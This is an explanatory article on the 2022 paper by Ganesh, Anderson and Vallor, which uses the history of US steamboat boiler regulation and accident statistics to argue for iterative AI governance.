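# The 2022 Paper by Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor on Steamboat Accidents and AI Governance

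## What the paper argues

In "If It Ain't Broke Don't Fix It", a 2022 conference paper, Bhargavi Ganesh, Stuart Anderson and Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh draw lessons for governing artificial intelligence (AI) from the United States government's response to steamboat accidents in the nineteenth century. AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and practices by which people steer and check the development and use of AI. Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor use the steamboat case to argue that governments can do a good deal to govern AI, though many scholars and policymakers doubt that governments can do this with the means they have.

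Ganesh was a doctoral student in Edinburgh's School of Informatics when the paper appeared. She came to AI from public policy, where she had studied how consumer finance rules affect marginalised groups. The Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Who's Responsible Anyway?* describes her doctoral project, which dealt with how regulators, organisations and professions can close the gaps in accountability that new technologies open. Anderson, a professor in the same school, supervised the project with Vallor. He has since worked with Ganesh on the governance of AI in hospitals, the subject of *The 'Wild West' of Medicine* by Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025). Vallor is a philosopher of technology who directs Edinburgh's Centre for Technomoral Futures and works on the ethics and politics of AI and robotics. Edinburgh Innovations' *Ensuring Responsible Governance of AI and Autonomous Systems* reports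 that she also leads a project on "responsibility gaps". A responsibility gap is a harm that society bears but for which nobody is held accountable.

The three presented their paper at We Robot, a yearly conference on robotics law and policy, held at the University of Washington in Seattle from 14 to 16 September 2022. The organisers had asked for anonymous abstracts for blind review (We Robot, *WR22*). The paper won a best paper award, which the University of Edinburgh announced the following month in *Informatics student wins best paper award* (2022). Bayes and Jenkins (2022), the policy lead and general counsel of Alphabet's robot company Everyday Robots, put the steamboat lesson first among their impressions of the conference. Ganesh said the people who had discussed the paper with her were legal scholars and experts in AI policy. Their approval is good evidence that the argument is useful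 to people in those fields, but weaker evidence that its history is accurate.

The account below relies on two short texts, neither of them independent of the authors. One is the summary that Vallor's centre published after the award, the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *CTMF PhD student receives Best Paper award at We Robot 2022 conference*. The other is the abstract of Ganesh's talk "Reframing Governance as Innovation", in Design Informatics' *BRAID x IDI Hybrid Seminar*. She gave a talk with the same title to a Cornell seminar in March 2024.

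### Steamboats and some basic terms

A steamboat's furnace turns water into steam inside a closed iron boiler, and the steam drives a piston that turns the paddle wheel. High-pressure boilers, common on American rivers, made engines powerful, light and cheap, but they put the iron under heavy strain. If a plate was thin or corroded, or if the water sank so low that the metal overheated, the boiler could burst and scald or kill the people around it. According to *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025), the first known explosion happened in 1816 on the steamboat Washington, and by 1848 there had been 233 explosions with 2,562 deaths. Congress responded with three main laws, the Steamboat Acts of 1838, 1852 and 1871. The law review article *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) includes these acts among its cases.

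Three terms recur in the debate about what AI policy can borrow from such laws. Inspection is the examination of a machine or system by someone with authority to refuse approval. Licensing is a rule that a person or product, such as an engineer or an engine, may not operate without official permission. Auditing is close to inspection, but an auditor mainly compares what an organisation does with a standard and reports the result, and somebody else may have to act on it. An independent auditor is neither employed nor funded by the party being examined. In current AI policy, "auditing" usually refers to outside assessment of a company's safety and security practices, as in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

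### The argument in steps

Put in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Sceptics describe AI as an entirely new phenomenon, so complex that governments cannot manage it without bold and unprecedented measures.
2. People once regarded the steamboat as ungovernable too.
3. The United States government nevertheless responded to steamboat accidents constructively, although it had few resources for governing a technology.
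4. It got there by trial and error. Regulation is a process of repeated correction, so it is a mistake to judge it as something that a government does once.
5. Governments today already have many tools for governing technology, and promising new proposals besides.

Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor conclude that these tools and proposals can make the use of AI safe and ethical if governments coordinate their use of them.

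The steamboat is a good counterexample to the sceptic's inference that a technology which looks ungovernable must be so. One such technology that a government later brought under workable rules is enough to refute the inference, and it hardly matters how much a boiler resembles a computer program. The resemblance matters a great deal for the more ambitious conclusion about AI, which is a forecast that known kinds of tools will work on a new technology. A biased loan decision may never come to light, whereas a burst boiler is impossible to overlook. An inspector can also test a boiler against a fixed pressure, and many AI systems have no equivalent threshold.

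The authors' reply on resemblance lies in how they describe AI. In her abstract, Ganesh refers to "sociotechnical" systems, which are made up of people and organisations as well as machines. The journalist Wendy M. Grossman (2022), in *Insert a human*, her column on the conference, identified the same word as that year's theme. On this view, the complexity of AI comes partly from the software and partly from the number of people who build, sell, adapt and use it. Steamboats had the second kind of complexity too. An explosion could be the fault of the boiler maker, the owner, the captain or the engineer on watch, and in the early years nobody could say with confidence which. According to *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, early laws placed responsibility on owners and captains, who did not know how to prevent explosions either.

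The Centre for Technomoral Futures calls the American response as a whole "constructive". A response can be constructive, in the sense of serious and open to correction, without saving many lives. Ganesh goes further in the abstract, writing that steamboat governance needed many instances of trial and error "before achieving its aims", which implies that it did achieve them. That is a causal claim, and *A modular risk concept for complex systems* gives a different account, in which the large fall in accidents came almost a century after the first explosions, once engineers understood why boilers burst and new standards applied that knowledge. The two accounts are compatible if the laws helped produce or spread the knowledge, but the laws deserve less credit if it would have come anyway.

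### Regulation as a repeated process

The paper's central idea is that regulation proceeds in rounds. Ganesh calls this process "iterative", meaning that a government makes a rule, sees where it fails, and makes a better one. There are two reasons to expect this pattern. Lawmakers must act on a new machine before anyone fully understands it. The machine and the way people use it also change while lawmakers learn, so a rule that was adequate when Congress passed it may become inadequate. The authors stress this second reason. They write that technology and human activity "co-evolve", and the safeguards have to keep changing with them.

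This is also their answer to a fear that Ganesh names in her abstract, that imperfect regulation will suppress innovation. Waiting until a law can be written well makes sense if the law is final, because its faults will be permanent. Faults matter less in a first attempt, and a government that has tried nothing has no failures to learn from. Ganesh made the point more sharply in *Policy Approaches for Building a Responsible Ecosystem* (2024), where she wrote that the description of AI as unprecedented had long served as an excuse for delay.

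If every failed law counts as a trial in a process of trial and error, no failure can count as evidence against the process. The trial-and-error claim therefore needs a test, and the natural one is whether each new law fixed a particular fault that the previous law had exposed. A legislature that only passed law after law would not meet it. The steamboat case can be tested this way because the statutes and accident records survive.

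The slow pace of revision is another difficulty. Fourteen years separate the first Steamboat Act from the second, and nineteen separate the second from the third. Revision at that pace would hardly reassure someone who worries that a bad rule will smother a young industry, and it does nothing for passengers in the meantime, since the errors in such a process are accidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that many industries accepted rigorous outside oversight only after disasters, citing American drug approval, which became compulsory after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. It expresses the hope that AI safety can improve a great deal "without catastrophe as a necessary catalyst". The Edinburgh argument is compatible with that hope, but the steamboat case shows a government learning after people had died, and it offers little guidance on how to learn sooner.

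### What the authors recommend

Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor draw two practical proposals from the history of steamboat accidents. They say that the steamboat case highlights the need for independent government auditors of AI. They are more tentative about licensing, saying only that the case indicates its potential usefulness.

The case for outside auditors is that a company examining its own product has an interest in passing it. An auditor who hopes the company will hire him again has the same interest to a lesser degree. Putting the auditor on the public payroll removes that problem, but "independent" is still a separate requirement from "government", because an agency can come to serve the industry it oversees, which political scientists call regulatory capture. Ganesh's later report cites aircraft certification as a warning, referring to Boeing and the American aviation regulator.

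Licensing is more powerful than auditing because it works in advance. An auditor may find a fault in a system that is already in use, whereas a licensing authority can keep the system out of use until its maker has shown that it is fit. That power probably explains why the authors add that AI will need innovative approaches to governance if regulation is to avoid creating perverse market incentives and worsening existing imbalances of power. A perverse incentive rewards the conduct that a rule should discourage. For example, if a law requires a licence only for systems on an official list of dangerous uses, a company gains by describing its product so that it falls off the list, without making it any safer. Licensing can also worsen imbalances of power. If a licence costs the same large sum for everyone, a big company can pay it easily but a small rival may have to give up, which protects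 the firms that were already dominant.

These cautions are in slight tension with the conclusion that existing tools can handle much of AI governance. The authors do not suppose that a government could apply the auditing and licensing used for steamboats to software unchanged, but they claim that a lawmaker who starts from such tools has less to invent. They also think that history helps to show where invention is necessary, because setting aside the problems that AI shares with earlier machines leaves the new ones, which policy can then target more precisely. In her 2024 report, Ganesh gives the example of open-source development, where anyone may adapt a freely available model and it becomes hard to trace where a harm began.

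### Different rules in different countries

Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor regard the lack of a single global standard for AI regulation as an opportunity, because countries that try different rules can learn from one another's results. Commentators often describe the disagreement between governments as a race that one model, American, European or Chinese, will win. The paper calls this picture false and ahistorical. It treats governance as a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only if another loses.

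They again use steamboats as evidence. They say American efforts inspired Britain to pass comprehensive steamboat regulation, while the United States took from Britain and France certain engineering standards and the idea of penalties for steamboat inspectors. Ganesh's 2024 report lists British Steam Navigation Acts of 1846 and 1851, which fall between the American laws of 1838 and 1852. These dates allow for influence in both directions but don't prove it, since two countries with the same problem of exploding boilers might have arrived at similar rules separately.

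The claim follows from the view of regulation as trial and error. A country working alone must try rules one after another, and may wait many years between trials, while several countries can run trials at the same time. For this to work, each country must be able to see how the others' rules turned out, which requires comparable public records of accidents. The authors are optimistic about differences between countries, but they do not address one drawback. A company that dislikes one country's rules may move its work to another, and governments that fear this may weaken their rules to keep it. An AI company can avoid rules this way more easily than a ferry on the Ohio, which could not escape an American inspector by registering in France, though a country can still set conditions for anyone who wants to sell there.

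### The title

Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor argue that the governance tools states have built up over two centuries still work. They object to people who would discard those tools, or put off using them, on the ground that AI is like nothing before it. The "it" in the paper's title, "if it ain't broke, don't fix it", refers to these tools, though a reader could easily take it to mean the AI industry and expect a case against regulation.

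Even so, the proverb makes them sound more conservative than they are. A government that followed it literally would never have passed a second Steamboat Act. In her talk, Ganesh says almost the opposite, that AI governance should itself "be viewed as an exercise in innovation". The two ideas are compatible if this innovation mostly means adapting and combining known instruments.

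## What the steamboat laws did

The statutes show how far each steamboat law corrected the faults of the one before, and that Congress did more than make safety rules. The historian Peter Maust distinguishes four kinds of government response to steamboat accidents: collecting information, testing inventions, imposing legal penalties and regulating comprehensively. Ganesh later used the same scheme. In practice, these responses overlapped. In the summer of 1838, Congress passed an act for testing devices against boiler explosions and, nine days later, a law with inspections and penalties. It was still collecting information in December 1840, when a congressman presented the House with Van Tyne's *Steamboat Accidents, Loss of Life, &c*, a list of accidents to American steam vessels since 1830.

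### The inquiry into why boilers burst

Congress first considered a law in 1824, after the Aetna exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. A bill to inquire into outlawing high-pressure boilers died in the House. The Treasury Secretary, William Crawford, advised that any legislation beyond fines would only create more mischief (White 2019, *Blood and Steam*).

The Helen McGregor exploded at Memphis in 1830. White puts the dead at about 40, but *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) puts them at about 60. The House instructed Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham to investigate, and he paid the Franklin Institute of Philadelphia, a society for the mechanical arts and applied science, to run experiments. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research.

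Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tested boilers and blew some of them up in a quarry outside the city. The team disproved the common belief that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. When they injected water into a boiler full of very hot steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they injected. This contradicted another common theory, that the water flashed into vapour and burst the iron.

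These results mattered for policy because they identified causes an inspector could look for, such as weak iron and a poor water supply, rather than a mysterious gas he could do nothing about. But they spread slowly. Apart from the report's serial publication in the Institute's journal, only 500 copies were printed, and few people on the rivers knew of it. Langlois and colleagues date wider understanding to 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report containing long abstracts of the old one.

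Some of the remedies were also known early. An 1832 bill would have provided federally funded inspections and forbidden crews to build up steam in a stopped boat without enough water in the boiler. The bill failed, and Congress adopted versions of both measures only in 1852. Later accidents seem to have increased political support for these measures more than knowledge of what to do.

### The Act of 1838

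The Moselle, which held the record for the fastest trip from Cincinnati to St. Louis, exploded near Cincinnati on 25 April 1838 when all four boilers burst at once. White counts 81 dead, while *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* gives about 150 dead or missing. The Senate had already passed a safety bill, and the disaster moved the House to act. Congress enacted its first steamboat safety law, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, ten weeks after the explosion. A Senate committee had considered the Franklin Institute's findings, according to the publisher's summary of *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*, a history of the bill, but the law included little of their technical content.

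Congress left the choice of inspectors to federal district judges. When an owner or captain applied, the judge appointed one or more "skilled and competent" people who had no interest in the manufacture of steam machinery. Judges knew little about boilers, and the people who did tended to have money invested in the business, so disinterested experts were scarce. Some inspectors had doubtful credentials. No central office supervised them, and a boat might meet a strict inspector in one port and a lenient one in another.

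The owner paid each inspector five dollars per inspection, twice a year for the boilers and once for the hull, and the inspector had no other income from the work. Under the Act, he earned the fee whether he passed or failed the boat, but he had a conflict of interest because an inspector who failed many boats could expect fewer owners to call on him. Langlois and colleagues describe the inspections as often perfunctory when they were not fraudulent. Independent government auditors would avoid this conflict, and Ganesh cautions policymakers against repeating past failures of audits and inspections.

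Even an honest inspector had little basis for judging whether a boiler was safe. Congress asked him to certify the age of the boilers and give his "opinion" on whether they were "sound and fit for use", but it set no limit on pressure and prescribed no test. No one can tell by looking at an iron plate how much pressure it will bear, and Langlois and colleagues regard even thorough visual inspections as essentially useless without a pressure test.

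Congress also misjudged the danger at landings, where most explosions happened. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the engine's main shaft, so they stopped when the boat stopped, while the fires kept burning. The Act required captains to open the safety valve at every stop to relieve the pressure, but the escaping steam carried away water that the stopped pumps could not replace.

The remaining provisions were legal penalties. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. In civil suits, an explosion was prima facie evidence of negligence, so the court presumed the owner or his crew to be at fault unless the owner proved otherwise. The rule made sense because explosions tend to destroy the evidence an injured passenger would need. The Supreme Court applied it in 1853 and upheld an award of $2,500 to a man who had been travelling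 free, according to Past Paper Hero's *The Steamboat New World v. King*. But few victims sued. Langlois and colleagues put this down partly to attitudes towards lawsuits at the time and partly to the owners' poverty, which often left successful plaintiffs unable to collect anything.

### The Act of 1852

Congress knew that the law lacked a boiler test long before it added one. In 1843 it asked a group of examiners to report whether hydrostatic pressure was the best way to test boilers, and what limit the law should set on steam pressure. In 1852 it required hydrostatic tests and set a pressure limit, 33 days after the wreck of the Henry Clay on the Hudson killed at least 70 people. The new Act has 44 sections and sets inspectors' pay port by port, so the wreck probably hastened a bill already well advanced.

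The Henry Clay had carried about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. *Boiler Wrecks* infers that an inspector must have thought two sufficient, but the lifeboat rule of 1838 applied only at sea and on the lakes, so a Hudson steamer was not required to carry any. The Steamboat Act of 1852 extended the requirement to rivers, though inspectors could let a river steamer carry only one lifeboat. The act also required a life preserver or float for every passenger.

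The main technical change was a yearly hydrostatic test. The inspector fills the boiler with cold water and pumps it above its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails will leak or split, whereas the same failure under steam would cause an explosion. Congress set the test pressure for high-pressure boilers at one and a half times the working pressure and capped it at 165 pounds per square inch (psi), which limited the working pressure to 110 psi.

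That limit applied to a new boiler 42 inches across, made of good iron a quarter of an inch thick. Inspectors had to rate every other boiler by its strength compared with this one. The strain on a boiler's wall grows in proportion to its diameter, so a 48-inch boiler of the same iron would be allowed 110 × 42/48, or about 96 psi, and the inspector would test it at 144. Inspectors in every district now had the same limit to apply, and the Treasury had to supply them with uniform instruments.

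Crews could defeat such a limit by weighing down the safety valve, which opens to release steam when the pressure gets too high. The Act made this a crime and let inspectors decide whether a boat needed one valve locked out of the crew's reach. Congress did not make locked valves compulsory on every steamer until an amendment of 1866, though Langlois and colleagues describe them as a requirement of the original Act.

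The Act also dealt with the danger at landings by requiring inspectors to confirm that a boat could feed its boilers "whether such vessel is in motion or not". Many boats could already do so by 1852 because owners had begun to fit a separately driven pump known as the "doctor", so Congress was making existing good practice compulsory.

Licensing replaced the vague duty to employ "experienced and skilful engineers". Some engineers had served apprenticeships of only three months. An applicant now had to satisfy a board of inspectors about his knowledge, experience, character and "habits of life". Licences lasted a year, and the board could revoke them. Pilots, who steered the boat, also needed licences. Districts exchanged the names of people they had refused to license, and an owner whose boat had failed inspection could not take it to another board until he had fixed the faults.

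The statute still required owners to contribute to the cost of inspections, although Langlois and colleagues write that the government would pay instead. Owners paid the customs office between $20 and $35 a year, depending on the size of the boat. Inspectors drew fixed salaries, from $200 in Vermont to $2,000 in New York and New Orleans, so they no longer lost income by being strict. An inspector who took any other fee lost his post and risked prison.

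Congress placed nine supervising inspectors, appointed by the President, above the local inspectors, and they met at least once a year to agree on rules. Congress also told them to take evidence from people with practical experience on why boilers exploded and whether "further legislation" was necessary. The Treasury Secretary had to report the results to Congress. This is the best evidence in the statutes for the Edinburgh argument, because Congress was already preparing for the next revision of the law when it made this one.

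The fate of the 1838 negligence rule is less clear. Langlois and colleagues report that Congress removed it at the owners' urging. However, the Act of 1852 does not expressly repeal the rule and has only a general clause repealing whatever was inconsistent with the Act. In *Dunlap v. Steamboat Reliance* (1880), a federal court in Georgia still treated a boiler explosion as prima facie evidence of negligence.

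Enforcement was uneven from the start. Soon after the Act came fully into force in March 1853, *Scientific American* complained in "Steamboat Inspectors" that the New York inspectors were not holding owners strictly to it. The Act also exempted ferries and tugs, and it left boats that carried only freight under the 1838 system.

### The Evans safety guard

The new regulator soon made a mistake of its own. In 1850, the Pittsburgh inventor Cadwallader Evans had perfected a "safety guard" that automatically warned the engineer when a boiler became unsafe. It relied on an alloy that melted at a chosen temperature. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, quotes a steamboat captain who had watched the Knoxville explode at New Orleans in December 1850 and wanted a federal law requiring the device.

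The Treasury Department made the guard the main part of its safety programme and had it on hundreds of steamboats by 1855. Officials saw it as protection against careless or incompetent engineers. The engineers called the guards "humbug" and "intolerable nuisances", and resented losing control of their machinery. Their complaint was partly about status, but the guard also apparently did not work well.

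The wording of the Act suggests one reason. Congress required one set of alloys that melted at the temperature of steam at the highest permitted pressure, and a second set that melted at the temperature of steam at ten pounds more. Near 110 psi, those ten pounds raise the temperature by only about six degrees Fahrenheit. Government and academic chemists spent years trying to make an alloy accurate enough. The engineers' resistance became public in 1859, and by the early 1860s the guard had fallen out of use.

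Congress kept the fusible metal but changed its purpose to detecting low water. In 1871 it required a plug of Banca tin, a pure grade of tin, in the part of the boiler that the furnace would heat most if the water ran low. Tin melts at about 450°F, roughly 100 degrees above the temperature of the water in a boiler at 110 psi, so the plug stays solid while water covers it and melts soon after the water has gone. It does not need to measure pressure precisely. This correction fits the idea of trial and error well, although it took most of two decades and much of the push for it came from people whom the Treasury had regarded as part of the problem.

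### The Sultana and the Act of 1871

The Sultana exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis on 27 April 1865 with more than 2,400 people on board, most of them Union soldiers returning home from Confederate prison camps. A later estimate puts the death toll at over 1,700, which makes the explosion the deadliest maritime disaster in American history. A boilermaker had at first refused to patch one of the ship's boilers without a more extensive repair, but gave in to pressure from the crew.

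The Act of 1852 already covered most of what went wrong, so better technical rules would have made little difference. It forbade inspectors to approve a dangerous boiler, required them to check boats between yearly inspections, and provided for a limit on deck passengers on voyages of 500 miles or more. *Boiler Wrecks* blames corruption and lax, fragmented enforcement, and argues that Congress therefore turned from writing stricter rules to applying the existing ones uniformly.

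The text of the 1871 law, *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life*, largely supports this. Congress created a supervising inspector-general, who worked under the Treasury Secretary and had to produce "a correct and uniform administration" of the inspection laws. He presided over the board of supervising inspectors, which now reviewed the work of every local board. The board's rules had the force of law once the Secretary approved them, so the board could respond to a new hazard without waiting for Congress. An inspector whose fraud or misconduct led to a death became liable for manslaughter. Congress also barred anyone with an interest in a patented safety device from serving as an inspector, and extended inspection to ferries, tugs and freight boats.

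The Act also changed the engineering rules. It kept the 110 psi standard for existing boilers, but limited the stress in new ones to one sixth of what their metal could bear before tearing. If *T* is the tensile strength of the plate, *t* its thickness and *r* the radius of the boiler, the highest working pressure is *Tt*/6*r*. For the standard boiler of 1852, made of iron that tears at 50,000 psi, the limit is about 99 psi. Builders who drilled the rivet holes and used a double row of rivets could add a fifth, raising the limit to 119 psi. Stronger materials and better workmanship therefore allowed a higher pressure, whereas the old rule had capped every boiler at the same pressure regardless of how well it was made.

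It is less clear that central control would have saved the Sultana. An official in Washington could not have watched a repair on the Mississippi. He could have dismissed or prosecuted negligent inspectors more reliably, which might have made them more careful, but the Act of 1852 already let the Treasury Secretary remove them.

Historians disagree about when the Steamboat Inspection Service began. Langlois and colleagues and Bernhardt date it to 1852, and *Boiler Wrecks* to 1871. The statutes resolve most of the disagreement. In 1871 Congress provided that the ten supervising inspectors "now in office shall continue", so it was reorganising a body that had existed since 1852. The phrase "steamboat inspection service" appears in the 1871 Act but not in the 1852 Act. The inspectorate therefore dates from 1852, and its single head and statutory name date from 1871.

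### Borrowing between Britain and the United States

Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor claim that American efforts inspired comprehensive steamboat regulation in Britain. This is doubtful if they mean the British Acts of 1846 and 1851, because the only comprehensive American law of the period came later, in 1852. Until then, British lawmakers could look only to the American Act of 1838 and its amendments, which Americans themselves considered a failure. They could have learned from that failure what to avoid, but this would be a weaker kind of inspiration than the claim suggests.

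The dates fit better with the claim that the United States took the idea of penalties for inspectors from abroad. In 1838 Congress required inspectors to swear an oath of impartiality but set no punishment for issuing a false certificate. In 1852, a year after the second British Act, it made this punishable by a fine of up to $500, six months in prison, or both. White also concludes that the English system provided a model for later American legislation. But fourteen years of careless and fraudulent certificates would have given Congress enough reason to punish inspectors without any British example.

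## What the accident statistics show

A law can correct the faults of an earlier law without preventing any explosions. The historian of technology John G. Burke argued in "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966) that federal law did make steamboats safer. As Langlois and colleagues summarise his account, an unregulated industry was failing its passengers while Americans clung to the belief that "the enlightened self-interest of an entrepreneur sufficed to guarantee public safety". Public anger at the deaths and pressure from people who understood the machinery then pushed Congress to pass better and better laws. Burke's account has been influential, and Mashaw (2008), a history of administrative law in the Yale Law Journal, used his title as the heading of its section on steamboats.

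The economists Richard Langlois, David Denault and Samson Kimenyi, who reused Burke's title with "Redux" added, doubted that the unregulated system was failing. They tested this with accident and traffic figures for the western rivers, meaning the Mississippi and its tributaries. Their paper is dated May 1994 and marked "first draft", and no later version seems to have appeared. RePEc's catalogue of Langlois's publications, *Richard N. Langlois*, lists it only as a working paper, though it gives journal versions for many of his other papers. It also seems that nobody has published a reply. The catalogue records only one article citing the paper, Selgin and Turner's *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (2011), which is about James Watt's patent.

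### Counting explosions against traffic

Boiler explosions on the western rivers rose from 17 in 1825–29 to 68 in 1847–51. These counts alone seem to support Burke, but they don't account for the growth in steamboat traffic. A traveller's risk depends on the number of explosions for a given amount of travel, usually measured in person-miles (one person carried one mile). Passengers and crews together travelled about 50 million person-miles in 1825 and more than 2,000 million in 1852.

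Earlier historians could not make this calculation because nobody had mileage figures. Economic historians estimated them in the 1970s, and Denault updated the estimates in his 1993 doctoral thesis. He also used directories of lost steamboats to correct the accident lists, which earlier writers had taken from newspapers and government reports.

The table gives five-year totals and averages calculated from these yearly data. The last column is an alternative measure, explosions per 1,000 tons of steamboats in service.

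| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per million person-miles | Explosions per 1,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 17 | 88 | 0.044 | 0.21 |
| 1833–37 | 45 | 437 | 0.023 | 0.17 |
| 1839–43 | 39 | 316 | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| 1847–51 | 68 | 817 | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| 1853–57 | 29 | 232 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

Explosions per person-mile fell by about four fifths between the late 1820s and the years just before the 1852 Act. Langlois and colleagues conclude that the system was never out of control and had been getting safer from the beginning.

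Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor also compare steamboats with later transport. Boiler explosions killed about 0.10 people per million person-miles in 1847–51. American cars killed 0.18 people per million vehicle-miles in the mid-1920s and 0.06 in 1957, and American railways killed 0.057 passengers per million passenger-miles in 1900. The comparison makes steamboats look safer than they were. A car often carries more than one person, so its rate per person-mile would be lower, and the steamboat figure covers only boiler explosions. According to Paskoff's *Troubled Waters*, most steamboat disasters had other causes, such as sandbars, ice and sunken trees.

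The early improvement is also less steady than it appears in the person-mile figures. Steamboats grew more crowded over the period, and a boat carrying twice as many people over the same route covers twice the person-miles, so its rate halves although its boilers are no safer. Tonnage avoids this problem but has the opposite fault, because it doesn't account for boats running faster and on more days each year. The true trend in boiler safety therefore probably lies between the two measures. By tonnage, the rate fell by about half before 1852 instead of four fifths, and most of that fall came around 1838–39. Both measures show little progress between the early 1840s and 1852.

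### Separating the law from the trend

If boilers were becoming safer anyway, a lower rate after 1852 does not by itself prove that the law worked. Langlois and colleagues therefore used regression, a method of estimating how much each of several factors contributes to a result when the others stay the same. Their equation is

ln(explosions per million person-miles) = *a* + *b*₁ × year + *b*₂ × ln(age) + *b*₃ × ln(crowding) + *b*₄ × *D*

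"Age" is the average age of the steamboats, which stands in for the age of their boilers, and "crowding" is the average number of people a boat carried. *D* is a dummy variable that equals 0 for every year up to 1852 and 1 from 1853 on. The coefficient *b*₄ therefore measures any sudden drop, beyond the trend, when the new law took effect.

The estimate of *b*₄ is −1.049. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means the rate after the law was about 0.35 (e^−1.049) times what it would otherwise have been, a fall of about 65 per cent. Based on the standard error, the 95 per cent range is wide, from a fall of roughly a third to one of roughly four fifths. For deaths, the same method gives a fall of 83 per cent, but the equation explains deaths much less well, since one explosion on a crowded boat can account for most of a year's deaths.

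Langlois and colleagues also projected what would have happened without the law, using only the pattern of the years before it. In 1853, travel on the western rivers totalled about 2,295 million person-miles. The projected rate was 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles, or about 22 explosions. The actual rate was 0.00218, or 5 explosions. From 1853 to 1860, the projected rates imply about 131 explosions, compared with the 47 that occurred.

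The actual rate was 77 per cent below the projection in 1853 but only 42 per cent below it in 1860. The gap more likely narrowed because of how the projection was made than because inspectors grew lax. The projection assumes that the rate would have fallen by about 12 per cent a year without the law, although the rate had hardly fallen since 1839. If progress had stalled, the projected rates are too low, and the law prevented more explosions than the comparison implies.

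The timing also suggests that the law worked. Explosions fell from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853, although traffic grew by an eighth. There were at least ten explosions in each of the six years up to 1852, and no more than ten in any of the eight years after it. In a letter that Scientific American printed in August 1853 as *The New Steamboat Law*, an engineer wrote that he believed no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries since January, whereas accidents had killed more than 500 people in the same months of 1852. He had helped to get the law passed, so he was not impartial, but Denault's figures also show an unusually safe year, with 10 deaths from explosions.

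### The law of 1838

Langlois and colleagues tried a similar dummy variable for the first Steamboat Act and found no statistically significant effect. They mention this in one sentence without printing the results, so readers cannot judge whether the estimate was close to zero or merely imprecise.

Explosions fell from 14 in 1838 to 7 in 1839, and by either measure in the table, the average rate in the five years after the 1838 Act was about half that of the five years before. This is weak evidence that the law worked. The rate from 1833 to 1838 had been unusually high, about twice that of 1831 and 1832, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal. The historian Louis Hunter, whom Langlois and colleagues quote, also dates the fully developed form of the western steamboat engine to the end of the 1830s. And it is hard to see how the Act could have halved the rate when its inspectors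 had no test for a weak boiler. It is fair to conclude that nobody has detected an effect of the law, though it may still have had one.

### Other reasons why boilers became safer

Much of the improvement came from the people who built and ran the boats, whatever the laws achieved. Hunter credits "plodding progress" by craftsmen and foremen, who learned to machine a shaft to hundredths of an inch instead of sixteenths, or redesigned a boiler so that a crew could clean it in three hours instead of six. This work was easier because builders had settled early on one basic design, a simple high-pressure engine fed by a row of cylindrical boilers.

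Several larger changes came shortly before 1852. The "doctor" feed pump came into wide use. Around 1850 glassmakers learned to make tubes that steam did not cloud, so an engineer could see the water level instead of opening a series of taps to find it. Boilermakers also replaced brittle cast iron with wrought iron in boiler ends. These improvements must have prevented some explosions, but they spread boat by boat and cannot easily explain a drop of two thirds within a year.

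Some of the technical progress after 1852 may have been an effect of regulation. The 1852 Act required steam gauges, which sped up their adoption, and inventors took out about 30 patents for them between 1850 and 1860, after almost none before. The Act's rule on feed water also pushed owners who didn't yet have a doctor, a separate pump that supplied water to the boilers, to buy one.

Langlois and colleagues also consider changes in ownership. Many boats belonged to groups of merchants and builders. Someone who owns a tenth of a boat gains only a tenth of the benefit from watching its engineer closely, while a sole owner gains all of it. Boats with a single owner rose from 19 per cent in 1830 to 27 per cent in 1860, while those with five or more owners fell from 24 to 14 per cent. But the share with five or more owners had first grown to nearly 32 per cent in 1840, so ownership was becoming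 more scattered in the 1830s, when explosion rates fell most clearly. Concentrated ownership may have helped reduce explosions after 1840.

Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor's boldest suggestion is that the federal government may have done more for safety through research, such as the Franklin Institute's experiments and the Patent Office report of 1849, than through rules. The conjecture is reasonable, but their figures do little to support it. The equation contains no measure of research or of who had read it. The rate had already fallen a long way before 1849, at a time when few people on the rivers knew of the experiments. The year after the report came out was a bad one, with 16 explosions and 256 deaths. The report may still have improved the 1852 Act or helped inspectors apply it, in which case research and regulation worked together and ranking them makes little sense.

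### How far to trust the result

The paper contains minor errors typical of a first draft. Its traffic figures for 1830 repeat those for 1828, and it gives two different explosion rates for each of the years 1854 and 1856. One test, which checks whether a single equation can describe the years before and after the law, contains a sign error. The correct test statistic is about 3.9, not the printed 5.3, but it still exceeds the threshold of 2.7, so the conclusion that the two periods differ holds.

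A more serious problem is that 36 yearly figures cannot reliably separate influences that changed together. Boats became more crowded over time, and the estimated effect of crowding varies widely between versions of the equation, even changing sign. The estimate for the 1852 law is more robust. Langlois and colleagues tested the timing of the break by moving the dummy variable to other years. They found no significant effect when it started in 1848 or 1850, and a significant effect, though weaker than in the original version, when it started in 1854 or 1856. One would expect this pattern from a lasting drop in 1853, because a dummy variable that starts slightly late still separates mostly dangerous years from mostly safe ones. A second model, designed for counts of events, also showed a significant fall after the law.

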